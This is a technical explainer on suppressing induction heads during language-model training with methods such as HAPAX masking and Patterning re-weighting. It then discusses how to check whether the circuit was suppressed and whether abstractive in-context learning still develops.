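The gradient leads to the same answer. In ordinary training, the logit of B rises in proportion to $1 - p_B$ when B is the correct token and falls in proportion to $p_B$ when another token is correct. These effects balance when $0.6(1-p_B) = 0.4p_B$, which gives $p_B = 0.6$. The mask removes all the increases but none of the decreases.

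HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against copying. Its effect resembles that of unlikelihood training, an earlier method that reduces repetition by adding a loss term to lower the probability of unwanted tokens. Şahin and colleagues mostly describe HAPAX as reducing the pressure to copy, though they also say it discourages repeated sequences.

Some of their results are consistent with this stronger effect. When they repeated a passage of natural text in the HAPAX model's input, its accuracy at continuing the second copy fell as training went on. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that an ordinary induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in Vanilla.

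The calculation may also explain why such heads would form. To give B a probability of zero, a model needs information that B followed the current token earlier, which prefix matching provides. In the example, a model that kept predicting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have an average loss of about 1.48 over the positions that count, compared with about 0.56 for the best predictor. Under the mask, a model can therefore lower its loss by finding earlier continuations and not predicting them. The mask opposes the circuit's copying step more directly than its matching step.

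This could make few-shot tests misleading. Suppose a prompt labels several film reviews "positive" or "negative", always after a colon. Once both labels have appeared, the best predictor under HAPAX would give neither any probability, because both have already followed a colon in the same context. The model could know how to classify the reviews and still avoid the correct answer. In the causal diagram, this is a direct effect of training on performance, so the model's failure would not show that classification depends on induction heads.

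A neutral mask would have to remove positions where copying fails as well as those where it succeeds. It could drop every position where the current token has appeared earlier, whatever token comes next. In the example sentence, this would mask positions 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11. But in a long context, common words and punctuation have nearly always appeared before, so the mask would remove far more of the training signal than HAPAX does.

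Şahin and colleagues used a random mask as a control. It removes copying successes and failures at the same rate, so it leaves the original optimum of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged and does not reproduce the pressure against copying. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, HAPAX reduces reliability to zero among the positions that count toward the loss, while random masking leaves it about the same.

### Masking similar tokens as well

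The exact-match rule leaves some opportunities for copying. The vocabulary contains separate tokens for "National" with and without a leading space, so if a phrase begins with one token and later reappears with the other, it is not an exact repeat. The model could still lower its loss by treating the two tokens as equivalent and copying the continuation.

Şahin and colleagues trained another model, Thresholded-HAPAX, to close this gap. They compared tokens by the cosine similarity of their input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two versions of "National" have a similarity of 0.84 in the Vanilla model.

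If $e_x$ is the embedding of token $x$, the rule masks position $j$ when there is an earlier position $i$ for which

$$\cos(e_{x_{i-1}}, e_{x_{j-1}}) > 0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(e_{x_i}, e_{x_j}) > 0.3$$

Both parts of the pair must therefore be similar. The rule covers every exact repeat, since identical tokens have a similarity of 1. The rule masked 21.8 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 52.5%.

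The threshold of 0.3 is deliberately low. On average, it treats about four neighbouring tokens as equivalent to each token, and they differ from it by an average of 3.65 single-character edits. Şahin and colleagues considered using spelling alone, but many tokens with similar spellings have quite different embeddings. Allowing up to three edits would have matched 34.8% of the pairs formed by a token and one of its 50 nearest neighbours, compared with 7.24% under the cosine rule. They preferred to compare embeddings because attention heads match internal vectors, so cosine similarity is closer to what a head can detect.

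If a capability survives a wider mask, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't need the circuit, but a failure is harder to attribute to suppressing the circuit. More than half of the tokens no longer contribute to the loss, including some that would have taught the model things unrelated to copying. The wider mask also discourages more kinds of repetition. By the same reasoning as before, the best predictor gives no probability to any token that resembles an earlier continuation of a similar token. If a task's answer is related to a word already in the prompt, the mask may directly discourage the correct answer. Şahin and colleagues therefore treat this model as an aggressive stress test rather than as their main experiment.

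### Calculating weights for the training data

HAPAX requires the researcher to know in advance which tokens reward the circuit. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed a way to calculate this from a trained model. They estimate how the model's components would respond to small changes in the data, then work backwards from a desired response to the data change that should produce it.

Their starting point is the equation

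$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

The vector $dh$ is a small change in how heavily training weights different pieces of data. The vector $d\mu$ is the resulting change in a set of measurements of the model's structure. The induction experiment uses one measurement for each attention head. The matrix $\chi$ contains the susceptibilities, which are how much each measurement responds to each piece of data.

To measure a head, Wang and Murfet hold all the other weights fixed and let that head's weights vary around their trained values. The measurement is the average rise in loss, with weights that fit the data better counting for more. It shows how tightly the data constrain the head. To estimate a susceptibility, they sample many nearby settings of the weights and record how the model's overall loss moves together with its loss on a particular token. For head $C$ and token $y$ in context $x$, the formula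 is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in loss when only head $C$ varies, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss over the data.

Given a desired change in structure, the smallest change in the data that should produce it is

$$dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which generalises division to matrices that have no ordinary inverse. Computing it splits $\chi$ into independent pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern across the heads with some strength. If the strength is 2, a change of 0.5 in the data should move the corresponding heads by one unit. If it is 0.1, the same movement requires a change of 10, which may be too large for the equation because it describes very small changes. Some structural changes may have no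 corresponding data pattern, in which case no re-weighting can produce them.

### Suppressing induction heads with weights

Wang and Murfet tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no multilayer perceptrons. Each token in the training data had 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Earlier work on this model had found that the second principal component of these values (a direction along which they vary) was associated with induction. This component accounted for only 2.24% of the variance in the original model, compared with 95.75% for the first. Tokens that repeated an earlier pair tended to have strongly negative values on the second component.

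The experiment used these values to set each token's weight in the loss. Tokens above 0 on the component kept a weight of 1, and tokens below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens in between received an intermediate weight, so a token at −1 had a weight of 0.5 in the suppression condition. Wang and Murfet trained four models in each condition for up to about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit usually forms.

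With a weight of 0, almost no prefix matching developed. The heads' susceptibility to repeated pairs was about a tenth of that in the baseline models, where every token had a weight of 1. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Baseline models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

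The derivation for HAPAX extends to these weights. Suppose that B is correct 60% of the time, as before, and that training gives a weight of $a$ to successful copies and a weight of 1 to everything else. The best prediction for B is then

$$p_B = \frac{0.6a}{0.6a+0.4}$$

| Weight on successful copies | Best prediction for B | For C | For D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
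| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Wang and Murfet assigned weights according to the principal component rather than by matching pairs exactly, so this only approximates their experiment. But it shows that a weight of 0 can train a model against copying here too, just as weights above 1 train it to copy more than the text justifies.

In principle, a small positive weight could make copying neither useful nor harmful. If a model that ignored the earlier context would give B a probability of 0.1, a weight of about 0.07 would make 0.1 the best prediction even for a model that used the context. The right weight would differ between positions, so a single value for all repeated tokens could not be neutral everywhere.

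Wang and Murfet's suppressed models showed almost no prefix matching, which also complicates the explanation of why the HAPAX model retained some. If a mask encourages models to find earlier continuations and avoid them, Wang and Murfet's training should have encouraged something similar. Perhaps such small models did not learn this less direct use of matching, or perhaps the weights removed it along with copying. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

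Suppression lowered scores for previous-token heads as well as induction heads, which could matter if previous-token heads contribute to other capabilities. In the one suppressed model for which Wang and Murfet report details, the heads' responses also changed somewhat for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Its loss on the original data was higher than the baseline's from about the time the induction circuit would normally form. The timing suggests that much of the extra loss came from the missing circuit, but it does not rule out other damage.

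Wang and Murfet showed that re-weighting can prevent induction heads from forming in a very small model. They measured the circuit and the loss but not few-shot learning, so their results don't show what that model could no longer learn.

The calculation also took a lot of compute. Training the small model required the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one sample through the network. Computing the susceptibilities required about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expect the relative amount of compute to fall for larger models and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities. When researchers already know which data are useful for a circuit, the HAPAX rule requires only the text. Patterning may be more valuable when nobody can describe those data in advance.

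### Matching the intervention to the claim

Each intervention leaves some way for the circuit or its function to survive. The last column lists possible controls for estimating the intervention's direct effects on the capability. Şahin and colleagues ran one of these, the random mask for HAPAX.

| Intervention | What it removes | What can survive | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty | Attention to the token that should be copied | Copying from a neighbouring position | An equal penalty on an unrelated attention pattern |
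| Head resets | Weights of heads that have begun to match | Matching that the same or other heads learn again | Resets of randomly chosen heads at the same times |
| Less repetitive text | Opportunities to copy | Copying, if enough reliable repetition remains | Removal of the same amount of randomly chosen text |
| HAPAX | Reward for exact repeats of a pair | Copying between similar tokens, and matching used to avoid repeats | A random mask of the same size |
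| Thresholded-HAPAX | Reward for similar pairs as well | Matching used to avoid repeats | A random mask covering 52.5% of tokens |
| Patterning with a weight of 0 | Training signal from the tokens most closely tied to the circuit | Learning from tokens with weaker ties to it, which keep some weight | The same set of weights assigned to random tokens |

The choice also depends on which part of the circuit the claim is about. HAPAX is well suited to testing whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn abstractive tasks, because its mask works directly against copying. It is less decisive for testing whether the model must learn prefix matching first, because matching remains useful under its loss. Testing a claim about previous-token heads would require a different intervention, perhaps clamping, which fixes chosen activations during training and can isolate a single step of the circuit.

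## Checking that the circuit was suppressed and what else changed

A manipulation check measures whether an intervention changed the circuit it targeted. Researchers need one because training interventions can backfire. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave extra weight in the loss to tokens that an induction head could predict. They expected this to help the heads form, and at some stages of training it did. But when they added the weight too early, the heads formed late or failed to form stably. They needed a comparison with a control model, which formed induction heads at about step 7,000, to see that the early weighting had suppressed the circuit.

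For HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues measured how well the model copied, where its heads attended, and what those heads wrote to the output. Each measurement can miss something the others detect.

### Copying random tokens

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the HAPAX paper, tested each model on 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of those tokens again. The model had to predict the 25th. Knowledge of language does not help here, and a model that guessed at random among the 25 tokens would be right 4% of the time. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower in HAPAX than in Vanilla, and 89% lower in Thresholded-HAPAX. These are relative reductions, so HAPAX still copied correctly about a third as often as Vanilla.

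The suppression was stronger earlier in training. At step 5,000, HAPAX had an accuracy of 13.3% and Vanilla 93.7%, a relative reduction of 86%. The reduction had shrunk to 66% by the end of training, probably because HAPAX regained some ability to copy. Without any recovery in HAPAX, Vanilla's accuracy would have had to fall to about 39%. Reporting only the final figure would hide this change, and the earlier figure matters more for a claim that the circuit must come before the capability.

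On repeated Wikipedia passages, HAPAX's accuracy rose before the decline described earlier. To explain the rise, Şahin and colleagues gave the model the same passages without the repetition, and its initial accuracy was the same. The early rise therefore came from better general prediction of text, and copying contributed little.

Poor copying does not prove that the circuit is missing. The induction heads could still work while a later component cancels the copied token, or the model could be bad at everything. Şahin and colleagues argue against the second possibility by pointing out that Thresholded-HAPAX copied almost nothing but still named the right capital for about 29% of countries.

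### Prefix matching during training

Şahin and colleagues calculated every head's prefix-matching score throughout training, using the same kind of random sequence. In Vanilla, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% at some point. Their scores rose suddenly early in training and later declined. In HAPAX, only one head ever scored above 80%, and prefix matching emerged gradually over about 1,800 steps.

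The size of the reduction depends on how one summarises the prefix-matching scores. Counting heads that scored above 80% suggests that HAPAX had less than a tenth as many strong induction heads as Vanilla. But the average score of the top ten heads was only about a third lower in HAPAX (40%) than in Vanilla (61%). In Thresholded-HAPAX it was 36%.

One HAPAX head, the fifth in layer 8 (L8H5), attended to the expected token almost 100% of the time. If a single strong prefix-matching head is enough for a model to learn abstractive tasks, HAPAX did not remove the prerequisite. The experiment is more informative about whether learning these tasks requires many such heads, a sudden rise in their scores, or effective copying.

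A model that copies well can also have a low attention score, as happened under the attention penalty. Researchers have to examine the output of a head that matches prefixes to find out whether the head also copies.

### What the remaining heads write to the output

A head affects the prediction through the vector it adds to the residual stream. The logit lens is a method that converts this vector directly into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

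$$\text{scores}^{(l,h)} = W_U\,W_O^{(l,h)}\,z^{(l,h)}$$

Here $z^{(l,h)}$ is the weighted sum of values the head collects, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix that turns this sum into the head's output. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses after its last layer to turn its internal state into logits. Şahin and colleagues applied the method to the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and recorded how often the token to be copied was among those with the highest logits. This happened less often in HAPAX than in Vanilla. Many of the HAPAX heads attended to the right token but promoted others.

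The logit lens measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head might also pass information to a later component that does the copying. Mean ablation includes this indirect effect. Şahin and colleagues took each head's average output over 10,000 samples of training text, ablated one head at a time at the last position, and calculated

$$\Delta^{(l,h)} = p_{\text{clean}}(r_s \mid x) - p_{\text{ablated}}(r_s \mid x)$$

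where $r_s$ is the token to be copied and $x$ is the input. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.30. If the probability falls to 0.20 after the ablation, the difference is 0.10 and the head was helping the model copy. If the probability rises to 0.35, the difference is −0.05 and the head was suppressing the token.

Şahin and colleagues found that six of HAPAX's top ten prefix-matching heads suppressed the correct token, versus two in Vanilla. They compare the six to anti-induction heads, which match prefixes as induction heads do but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

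They ablated heads only at the last position so that previous-token heads could still function at earlier positions. Ablating a previous-token head at every position would also stop the copying, so a researcher could mistake that head for an induction head.

The six-to-two comparison of heads reflects only the direction of each effect, not its size. HAPAX still copied about a third as often as Vanilla, so a few heads that support copying must sometimes outweigh those that oppose it. Probability differences are also hard to compare between models that copy at different rates. If the correct token has a probability near zero, ablating a helpful head can hardly lower it, while ablating a suppressing head can raise it a lot. This limit would affect changes in logits less, but Şahin and colleagues chose probabilities because probabilities tracked task accuracy most closely.

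### Heads that change their role

A head that suppresses a token at the end of training may not have done so earlier. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied ordinary Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. A 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 before recovering. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine additional runs that varied the random seed, data order or initial weights.

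Heads that copied the repeated name were part of the cause. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, another head lowered that name's logit, but at step 2,000 this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Copying therefore affected the output before suppression developed. The six suppressing heads in HAPAX may also have behaved differently when abstractive ability first appeared, so ablating them only at the final checkpoint is not enough.

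Dahiya and Blondin's procedure is also stricter in other ways. They chose the copying heads on one set of prompts and tested them on prompts with different names and sentence templates, so a head could not appear important merely because they had selected it for its effect on the test prompts. They also replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained no repeated name. An average over unrelated text would have removed information about the sentence's form as well as about the repetition.

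To confirm that these heads copied a particular name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that the heads read at the name's first mention with those for the other name. The heads then shifted their support towards the other name in all four models tested.

A similar swap would clarify the evidence about HAPAX. Researchers could replace the value that a head reads at the position of $r_s$ with the value for another token. An induction head should then raise the new token's logit, and an anti-induction head should lower it. If neither happened, the head's attention to that position might serve some other function.

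### Why some prefix matching remained

Previous-token heads may lead later heads to match prefixes even when copying isn't rewarded. The evidence comes from the cross-checkpoint patching experiment described earlier, in which inserting activations from another checkpoint into a model with random weights raised its highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122.

Şahin and colleagues took the activations from layer 4 of Vanilla at step 5,000 and inserted them into the same model at step 0. Layer 4 contained the first strong previous-token head, and neither it nor any earlier layer contained a strong prefix-matching head.

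The three heads with the highest scores after patching were all among the top five in the fully trained Vanilla model. The chance of this would be less than one in 10,000 if every head in the later layers were equally likely to rank that high. HAPAX started from the same random weights, and two of its three strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training, including L8H5, also scored higher in the patching test. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match prefixes, which appears once they receive the necessary information. Şahin and colleagues conclude that this tendency may partly explain the prefix matching that remains in HAPAX.

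No random head scored above 0.122, while the top ten heads in HAPAX averaged 0.40 and L8H5 scored close to 1. Training must therefore have strengthened the pattern, even though HAPAX removed the reward for copying. One possible reason is that the mask rewards the model for finding earlier continuations so that it can avoid them, as explained in the previous section.

The patch also inserted everything else the first layers had computed, so the small rise may not come from previous-token information alone. Patching in a trained layer from before the first strong previous-token head would help separate the effect of previous-token information from the effect of the rest. Running the test with another seed would also help, because different initial weights should favour different heads.

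### The random mask

Şahin and colleagues stopped training their random-mask control at step 5,000, when the three models compared as follows:

| Model | Random-repetition accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

With 1,000 test sequences, the margin of error on the two higher accuracies is about 1.5 percentage points, so the data show no difference in copying between Vanilla and the random mask. Their losses were also similar. The control therefore rules out the amount of missing signal as the main reason for HAPAX's poor copying at that stage.

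The randomly masked control does not match the kind of token that HAPAX removes. HAPAX removes repeated phrases, which are often easy to predict, so the model learns only from positions where an exact repeat would be wrong or impossible. Those positions make up about 68% of the training signal in Vanilla and in the randomly masked model, but all of it in HAPAX. The extra emphasis on new material might help with abstractive tasks even if suppressing the circuit has no effect on them. A closer control would mask the same number of easily predicted tokens that are not exact repeats.

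Stopping the control early is a more serious limitation for the capability results. It ended at step 5,000, after roughly 10.5 billion tokens, which is about a quarter of the way through the main run. In two later runs with other seeds, accuracy on abstractive tasks whose examples did not contain the answer stayed below 3% until step 3,000. The control therefore covers only the beginning of the rise in abstractive accuracy and cannot show how random masking affects the final level. Completing it would have taken roughly another 430 hours on an A100 GPU at the speed of the main runs.

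A random mask covering 31.7% of tokens also cannot show how much of Thresholded-HAPAX's poorer performance comes from its greater loss of training signal.

### What else changed

HAPAX's validation loss was 1.09 higher than Vanilla's at step 5,000. If all the extra loss came from the 31.7% of positions that an exact repeat would predict, it would average about 3.4 at those positions, and HAPAX would give the correct token a probability about 31 times lower than Vanilla does. We should expect a large penalty at these positions in a model trained against copying, so the higher loss does not necessarily mean that HAPAX is worse at predicting text in general.

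Şahin and colleagues compared the losses of HAPAX and Vanilla at the 50th and 500th tokens, using only samples where induction could not predict either token correctly. HAPAX had lower losses at both positions. However, this comparison favours HAPAX, which has learned that an exact repeat is never the answer, because that is always true of the tokens tested. It would be fairer to use positions where the current token is new to the context, so that neither model has an earlier continuation to copy or avoid.

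Average loss can also hide changes in particular abilities. In the 160-million-parameter model studied by Dahiya and Blondin, loss on a fixed sample of text kept falling while accuracy on the name task was below 50%.

HAPAX also changed the text that the model generated. Şahin and colleagues gave Vanilla and HAPAX the first 20 tokens of various documents and had them generate up to 128 more. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated the fluency of 100 continuations from each. It rated 84% of Vanilla's continuations as not fluent, and more often rated HAPAX's as somewhat fluent. Vanilla tended to repeat itself early, so this test partly measures the repetition that HAPAX was designed to reduce. The better ratings do not show that the model had learned more about language.

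The mask affected more than the induction heads, since HAPAX also relied less on previous-token heads. Ablating the top two in Vanilla reduced few-shot accuracy to almost zero. The same kind of ablation reduced accuracy less in HAPAX, and less still in Thresholded-HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning is spread across more components in the masked models. The difference could also arise because previous-token heads matter most when induction heads use their output.

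Function-vector heads still developed in HAPAX. Concept induction heads did too, with scores similar to those in Vanilla. HAPAX suppressed copying of exact tokens but left copying of words by meaning largely intact. It therefore cannot show whether abstractive learning would survive without any copying, especially for tasks such as translation that involve concept induction heads.

### Seeds, training length and cost

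The main HAPAX and Vanilla runs used the same seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights. This makes the two models easier to compare, but a single pair can't show how much the results depend on the seed. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs for 18,000 steps each.

| Seed | GPU | Vanilla heads above 80% | HAPAX heads above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 (main run) | Nvidia A100 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
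| 1337 | AMD MI250X | 8 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| 2807 | AMD MI250X | 9 of 128 | 2 of 128 |

The gap between Vanilla and HAPAX is much larger than the variation between seeds. Three pairs are too few to estimate that variation precisely, but the reduction in strong prefix-matching heads is unlikely to be due to one unusual seed.

The additional runs used different seeds, GPU software and attention code from the main runs. Şahin and colleagues also changed the number format, because some values became too small for the original 16-bit format on the AMD hardware. Both models in each new pair used the same setup, so comparing them is still fair. But it is impossible to tell whether Vanilla had fewer strong heads in these runs because of the seed or the setup.

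The main runs were long enough for induction heads to form. For the batch size and context length used here, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that the heads appear after about 0.8 billion tokens. The models trained on 41.7 billion, about 50 times as many. This is good evidence that HAPAX did not just briefly delay the usual sudden rise.

The main run was too short to fully follow mechanisms that develop later. It covered only about 14% of the original Pythia training, in which function-vector heads kept strengthening until the end. HAPAX can therefore show whether abstractive ability begins to develop under suppression, but a difference from ordinary training could still appear later.

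Each 1-billion-parameter run took 72 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about 576 A100-hours. Şahin and colleagues also trained a Vanilla and a HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters, each on 52.4 billion tokens, which took about 1,344 A100-hours per model. The larger HAPAX model also struggled to copy. The researchers left out Thresholded-HAPAX at this size because of the compute required. Every additional seed or control requires another training run, whereas test-time ablation can reuse a single trained model.

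### Checks to look for before the capability results

Readers should look for the following evidence before interpreting a capability result from any suppression experiment. The right-hand column gives the mistake each check helps prevent.

| Evidence | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The circuit's behaviour at many checkpoints, with absolute accuracy and a chance level | Assuming that suppression at the end of training was equally strong when the capability developed |
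| Scores for every component, including the strongest one left | Overlooking a single component that may be enough to support the capability |
| Ablation of the remaining components, one at a time and as a group | Treating an attention pattern as proof of what a component does, or missing components that cover for one another |
| A control that removes a similar amount and kind of training signal, trained for the full run | Attributing a direct effect of the training change to the circuit |
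| Loss on text where the intervention neither rewards nor penalises the model's predictions | Confusing general damage with the intended loss of one behaviour |
| Several seeds, with each pair of models trained on the same hardware and software | Mistaking ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the intervention |
| A run much longer than the circuit and the capability normally need | Mistaking a delay for a permanent absence |

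## Measuring whether the capability still develops

HAPAX models copied poorly, although a few of their heads still matched prefixes. To see whether abstractive in-context learning developed anyway, Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks. They took 26 from the collection Todd and colleagues assembled to study function vectors, and added eight that require translating a single word into English.

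Of the other tasks, eleven test factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Eight involve applying a rule to the letters of a word, and four involve word forms and meanings, such as plurals and antonyms. Three are sentence-level tasks: labeling a film review, categorizing a news story, and giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

Each prompt contained five worked examples and a new case. The model generated eight tokens, which had to begin with the expected answer. The answer key could be strict. One example in a French prompt translates *argile* as "mud", although "clay" is the usual translation. This affects all the models equally, which is one reason to pay more attention to comparisons than to absolute scores.

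The main summary is macro accuracy, the average of the 34 task accuracies. Every task has the same weight, even though the country-currency task has 93 test items and the news task has 5,000. On most tasks, all three 1-billion-parameter models did better with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not just recalling facts from training.

### Results at two model sizes

Şahin and colleagues ran every task in two ways. In standard prompts, they chose the five examples at random. Under target exclusion, they chose examples so that none had the correct answer as its label. The last column counts only tasks on which the two models differed significantly.

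| Suppressed model | Prompts | Vanilla | Suppressed model's accuracy | Tasks on which the suppressed model did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPAX, 1B | Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% | 13 of 22 |
| HAPAX, 1B | Target exclusion | 15.1% | 22.1% | 26 of 28 |
| Thresholded-HAPAX, 1B | Standard | 20.6% | 10.9% | 7 of 24 |
| Thresholded-HAPAX, 1B | Target exclusion | 15.1% | 12.8% | 16 of 26 |
| HAPAX, 2.8B | Standard | 23.0% | 25.2% | 19 of 27 |
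| HAPAX, 2.8B | Target exclusion | 18.4% | 30.3% | 29 of 29 |

On standard prompts, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 1.1 percentage points below Vanilla. The sentence-level tasks account for all of this deficit. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averaged 20.4% and Vanilla 18.8%.

The extractive tasks show that the same kind of test can detect a loss. HAPAX did worse than Vanilla on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. In choosing the first of five words, Vanilla was 95.6% accurate and HAPAX was 17.1% accurate, slightly below the 20% expected by chance.

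The abstractive average is less sensitive to a decline than it may appear, because Vanilla scored below 10% on 15 of the 34 tasks and had little room to fall on them. Scoring zero on all 15 would have lowered its average by only 1.9 points. Most of the evidence about whether the capability survived therefore comes from the tasks that Vanilla did reasonably well.

### Testing the differences

Both models answered the same test items, so Şahin and colleagues compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If Vanilla alone answered $b$ items correctly and HAPAX alone answered $c$, the usual statistic is

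$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If the models were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time.

On the country-capital task, the reported percentages correspond to 56 correct answers out of 189 for Vanilla and 80 for HAPAX, so $c$ must exceed $b$ by 24. If HAPAX also got all of Vanilla's 56 right, then $b = 0$, $c = 24$ and the statistic is 24. If the models had no correct answers in common, then $b = 56$, $c = 80$ and the statistic is about 4.2. The statistic exceeds the 3.84 threshold either way, even though the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap slightly.

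With 34 tasks and a threshold of 0.05, we should expect about 1.7 significant results even if the models never truly differed. Şahin and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for this. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

It accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. This is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results at or below 5%.

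These tests account for variation among test items but not among training runs. A significant result means that these two models probably differ on that kind of question, but another pair with different seeds might not. This matters because, when the models had to capitalise a full word, HAPAX did significantly worse than Vanilla at 1 billion parameters (59.0% against 78.2%) but significantly better at 2.8 billion (81.3% against 72.8%).

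A non-significant result also doesn't show that two models are equal, especially on a task with only 93 items. To judge whether the capability survived, it is more useful to estimate how large the loss could be. If the reported margins are treated as independent, the average loss on standard prompts at 1 billion parameters is between about 0.4 and 1.8 points.

### Why researchers exclude the target

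Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one usually appears among the examples. A model can then do fairly well by repeating labels it has seen. For instance, the task of matching musicians to their instruments has only four labels. Vanilla scored 23.9% in standard prompts, about what it would get by guessing at random among four equally common labels. Under target exclusion, it scored 0.0%, and its accuracy on the news task fell from 32.7% to 0.3%.

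This agrees with earlier work on ordinary models. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. When three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, it labelled nearly 90% of inputs negative. GPT-3 also repeated answers from the prompt's examples in tasks that required it to generate a word rather than choose a class.

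Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of Vanilla's standard accuracy came from copying labels, and the results on these tasks support them. But target exclusion removes the benefit of copying and also makes every label in the examples a wrong answer, so a model that tends to repeat those labels loses accuracy. Such a model could be able to classify news stories and still score poorly. Vanilla's 15.1% may therefore understate its abstractive ability.

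### Succeeding by elimination

HAPAX has the opposite tendency because its loss trains it not to repeat a continuation it has already seen. Target exclusion can make this an advantage, because the model can get closer to the right answer by ruling out the labels in the prompt.

The film-review task shows the problem most clearly. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX's accuracy rose from 28.8% in standard prompts to 86.7% under target exclusion. Todd and colleagues describe the data as 1,167 short reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and Şahin and colleagues used the same number of items. With only two labels, excluding the correct one means that all five examples have the wrong one. A model could therefore answer correctly by giving the opposite of the examples' label, without using the content of the review.

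This explanation is an inference from the label set and the HAPAX loss, whereas Şahin and colleagues take the target-excluded results as evidence of improved abstractive ability. HAPAX's standard score of 28.8% supports the inference, because it is well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. If the labels are equally common, both appear among five random examples about 94% of the time, so a model that avoids repetition would tend to avoid both.

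The model might know how to classify reviews but avoid the correct label in standard prompts, in which case target exclusion could reveal this knowledge. The reported scores cannot distinguish this possibility from elimination because both lead to the same answer. A better test would use five negative examples followed by another negative review. A model that read the review should answer "negative", while one that relied on elimination would answer "positive".

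Elimination can also help when there are more than two labels. The multiple-choice task has five possible letters, and under target exclusion only four of them can appear as answers in the examples. If these four are equally common, a model that ignores the question and guesses among the letters not used as answers in the examples would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. The last column below gives the accuracy of guessing by elimination for each task, assuming the model knows every possible label.

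| Task (2.8B models) | Possible labels | Vanilla, standard → excluded | HAPAX, standard → excluded | Expected from elimination alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 61.9% → 20.6% | 28.8% → 86.7% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 5 | 19.9% → 14.0% | 17.0% → 44.3% | 59% |
| News categories | 4 | 42.0% → 3.4% | 23.7% → 35.9% | 81% |
| Musicians' instruments | 4 | 21.0% → 2.4% | 1.6% → 5.3% | 81% |

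All four HAPAX scores under target exclusion are below what elimination alone could produce, so a model could achieve them without understanding the question. The instrument task also suggests that elimination has limits, because a model can easily guess that the alternative to "negative" is "positive" but has no similar way to work out which instrument is missing.

Şahin and colleagues report on their project page that the gap between standard and target-excluded accuracy averaged 4.7 points for Vanilla and 0.8 for HAPAX. They interpret this as evidence that label copying affected HAPAX less. But at the end of the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, target exclusion lowered Vanilla's average accuracy by 4.6 points and raised HAPAX's by 5.1. The larger HAPAX model was therefore about as sensitive to the labels in the prompt as Vanilla, but in the opposite direction.

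At 1 billion parameters, target exclusion moved HAPAX from 1.1 points behind Vanilla to 7.0 points ahead. The three sentence-level tasks account for nearly half of that change, though they make up fewer than a tenth of all the tasks.

### Tasks whose answers rarely repeat

When a task has many possible answers, five examples rule out very few of them, so standard prompts seldom contain the correct answer and target exclusion removes little. Both models could do three such tasks reasonably well. The scores below are for standard prompts.

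| Task | Test items | Vanilla, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Vanilla, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 189 | 29.6% | 42.3% | 48.7% | 61.4% |
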